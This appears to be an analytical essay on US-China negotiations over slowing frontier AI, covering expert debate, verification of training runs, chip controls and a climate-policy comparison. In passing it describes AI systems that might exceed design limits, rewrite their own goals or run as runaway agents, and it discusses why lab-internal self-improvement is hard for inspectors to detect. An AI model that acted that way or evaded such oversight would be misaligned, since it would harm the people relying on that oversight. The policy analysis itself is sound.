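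On September 28, a foreign journalist told Guo Jiakun that the new mechanism looked more like the American approach, which is limited to safety and warnings between particular parties, than like the broad multilateral rules China had always wanted. The journalist then asked whether China was changing its position, The Paper reported. Guo, who had complained of fearmongering two weeks earlier, did not say. According to Xinhua, he replied that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI, and that China was also willing to stay in touch with the United States through their dialogue.

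The November summit of Pacific Rim economies in Shenzhen was the obvious occasion to follow up. But Treasury Secretary Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng did not appear to meet on the subject there, according to *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* (Kanchwala, 2026). In early December, the status of both the dialogue and the channel was unclear.

### Three Chinese experts in Hong Kong

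Senior Chinese experts publicly discussed the American proposals on December 2, two days after Amodei's second essay, at the International AI Cooperation and Governance Forum. The Hong Kong University of Science and Technology held the forum with Tsinghua and the National University of Singapore. The *South China Morning Post* reported the debate the next day, and Kanchwala summarises its account.

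Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on China's national advisory committee for AI strategy, said that "development is paramount". *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) quotes him opposing restrictions imposed "simply because of one concern or another". He wanted regulators to focus on making AI trustworthy.

Gong Ke, who runs a Chinese institute for AI development strategy, said that evidence and market forces should set the pace of AI, not powerful people with vested interests. This is a polite form of the fear-marketing charge. He called AI an engineered system rather than an uncontrollable force of nature, and compared it with civil aviation, which keeps innovating under strict safety rules.

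Gao and Gong both rejected a general slowdown, but they left more room for agreement than the headlines suggested. Gao accepted restrictions on systems that might exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals, which is close to the capability thresholds in Amodei's November plan. Gong's comparison with aviation supports Amodei's position at least as well as his own, because a new airliner cannot carry passengers until a regulator certifies it, regardless of demand.

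Xue Lan, the Tsinghua dean who moderated the session, raised the best objection to Gao's approach. He warned that even a frontier lab might not foresee that a model was about to exceed its limits. A rule that applies only to systems able to rewrite their goals is little use if the developer discovers that ability afterwards. Regulators would then need a margin of safety that included testing during training and a pause whenever the results were unclear, which would in practice slow development.

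None of the three was speaking for the government, but Gao's priorities match the official texts, so Beijing probably doesn't hold a very different view in private. Gong also wanted mandatory incident reporting, and asked the two countries to agree on what counts as an AI accident and which accidents they must report to each other.

### A speed limit or a ceiling?

For a joint slowdown, the two countries would need to define what they were slowing in similar terms, and their choice would affect who gains. If American labs are nine months ahead and both countries agree to work at half speed, Chinese labs would need eighteen months instead of nine to reach today's American level. China would stay behind for twice as long, even though both countries had slowed by the same proportion.

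Unlike a speed limit, a shared ceiling would let China catch up. Chinese labs could keep working at full speed and match today's best American model in nine months, while neither country could go beyond it until researchers knew how to control a stronger one. China would therefore prefer the ceiling and America the speed limit, even if both feared the same thing.

The capability thresholds Amodei now favours set a limit that a lab can pass by showing that its model is safe. If Washington offered China the same thresholds, Chinese labs could catch up before they had to slow down, which would erase the lead Amodei wants to widen.

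Another possible limit is one on recursive self-improvement, which the Chinese government might tolerate because it would leave most of its plans for AI alone. Sheehan describes Xi as seeing AI mainly as something that will improve many industries, and the government's "AI+" plan aims to put AI into factories, laboratories and the rest of the economy. Zhipu would not find such a limit tolerable, since it has sold investors on this kind of research.

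### What could an inspector see?

Each country would also need to know whether the other was complying. Large training runs are fairly hard to hide. A run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 69 million chip-hours if each chip performs 400 trillion operations a second. To finish in 90 days, a lab would need about 32,000 chips running continuously. They would draw about 45 megawatts at 1.4 kilowatts each, including cooling, which is enough for a large town. An inspector could look for the buildings, power lines and chip deliveries that a site of that size would need.

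Recursive self-improvement is much harder to spot. The chips that run models for customers can also run agents that write training code or generate data for the next model, and the two uses look alike from outside the building. An inspector would have to read the lab's records to tell them apart. Anthropic let METR, an American group, see such evidence but redacted much of it from the published report. It is hard to imagine the company showing the same records to a Chinese inspector, or DeepSeek showing its own to an American one.

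A treaty could therefore limit big training runs with some confidence, but the countries would have to trust each other about much of the research. Inspectors from a third country or an international body might be easier to accept, and would suit Beijing's preference for the United Nations, but they would still learn secrets worth billions of dollars.

### Who can offer the chips?

Chip controls help verification in one way, since chips are easier to track when few companies can buy them. But keeping the controls in place after China agrees to slow down makes the offer worse for China, as in the last row of the table of scores. Lifting them gradually as China passed inspections would give Beijing a reason to comply and let Washington withhold further relief if it didn't.

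Amodei wants the slowdown, but he has no chips to offer China and favors tighter export controls. Trump, who could offer chips, doesn't want a slowdown. In December 2025 he announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 processors to China if the U.S. government received 25 percent of the sales (Fortune, 2026). Officials in Beijing can therefore reasonably hope to get more chips for money or trade concessions, without slowing down.

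The chip controls may also become less useful in negotiations. Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese commentators in July expected Washington to tighten the controls but thought this would only push Chinese companies to build their own supply. If those companies succeed, America will have less to offer later. The commentators had reason to sound confident even if they weren't, because a country that seems desperate for chips will have to concede more to get them.

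### How China changed its mind about the climate

China came to take climate change seriously after first suspecting foreigners of exploiting the issue. Kyle Chan, who writes about Chinese technology and industry, compared AI risk with climate change in *How China became climate-pilled* (2026), published on August 30, before the dispute over Amodei's essay.

China had severe electricity shortages in the 1980s and 1990s. Peak demand often exceeded supply by 10 to 20 percent, and many areas had rolling blackouts. China helped found the UN's climate science panel in 1988 and officially accepted that climate change was a problem, but it resisted binding commitments that might slow its growth. Some influential commentators went further and claimed that the West was using climate change to hold China back, which they called a "low-carbon conspiracy" (低碳阴谋). The *Global Times* argument about AI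 safety in September was similar.

Chan thinks Chinese leaders changed their minds about climate change after studying the danger to China itself. Twelve government agencies spent four years on a national assessment, which they published in 2006. It found that climate change was already threatening the country's ecosystems and food supply, partly through worse droughts. In 2011 clean technology became a core part of the five-year plan, and talk of a conspiracy died away, possibly in part because of censorship.

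Chan argues that cheaper energy security can't explain everything China did next, because the government also tried to move away from coal, which is abundant in China. He concludes that Chinese leaders could come to take large-scale AI risks seriously for their own reasons, without first believing that AGI is close.

This appears to have begun. Hu Naying's institute reproduced the July behaviour in its own tests, much as the 2006 assessment replaced foreign claims with Chinese findings. *Qiushi* has also printed a warning about an intelligence explosion. A study of what runaway agents could do to Chinese banks or power stations would probably persuade more officials than another essay on AI risk from San Francisco.

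But accepting the climate danger did not lead China to accept limits. In 2007, a year after the assessment, President Hu Jintao said that rich countries should cut their emissions first, and that for developing countries economic growth and people's livelihoods were the "first priority" (第一要务). Framework 3.0 uses the same four characters for AI development. China's emissions kept rising for well over a decade after his speech.

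Clean technology also gave Chinese companies solar panels, batteries and electric cars to sell, so acting on the climate became a way to grow. Slowing down AI offers no comparable way to grow. Companies could sell testing tools and safer agents, which might encourage China to make its AI safer, but not to build it more slowly.

Time is another problem, because Amodei was worried about the next 6 to 12 months. The assessment took four years, and another five passed before the five-year plan that put clean technology at its centre.
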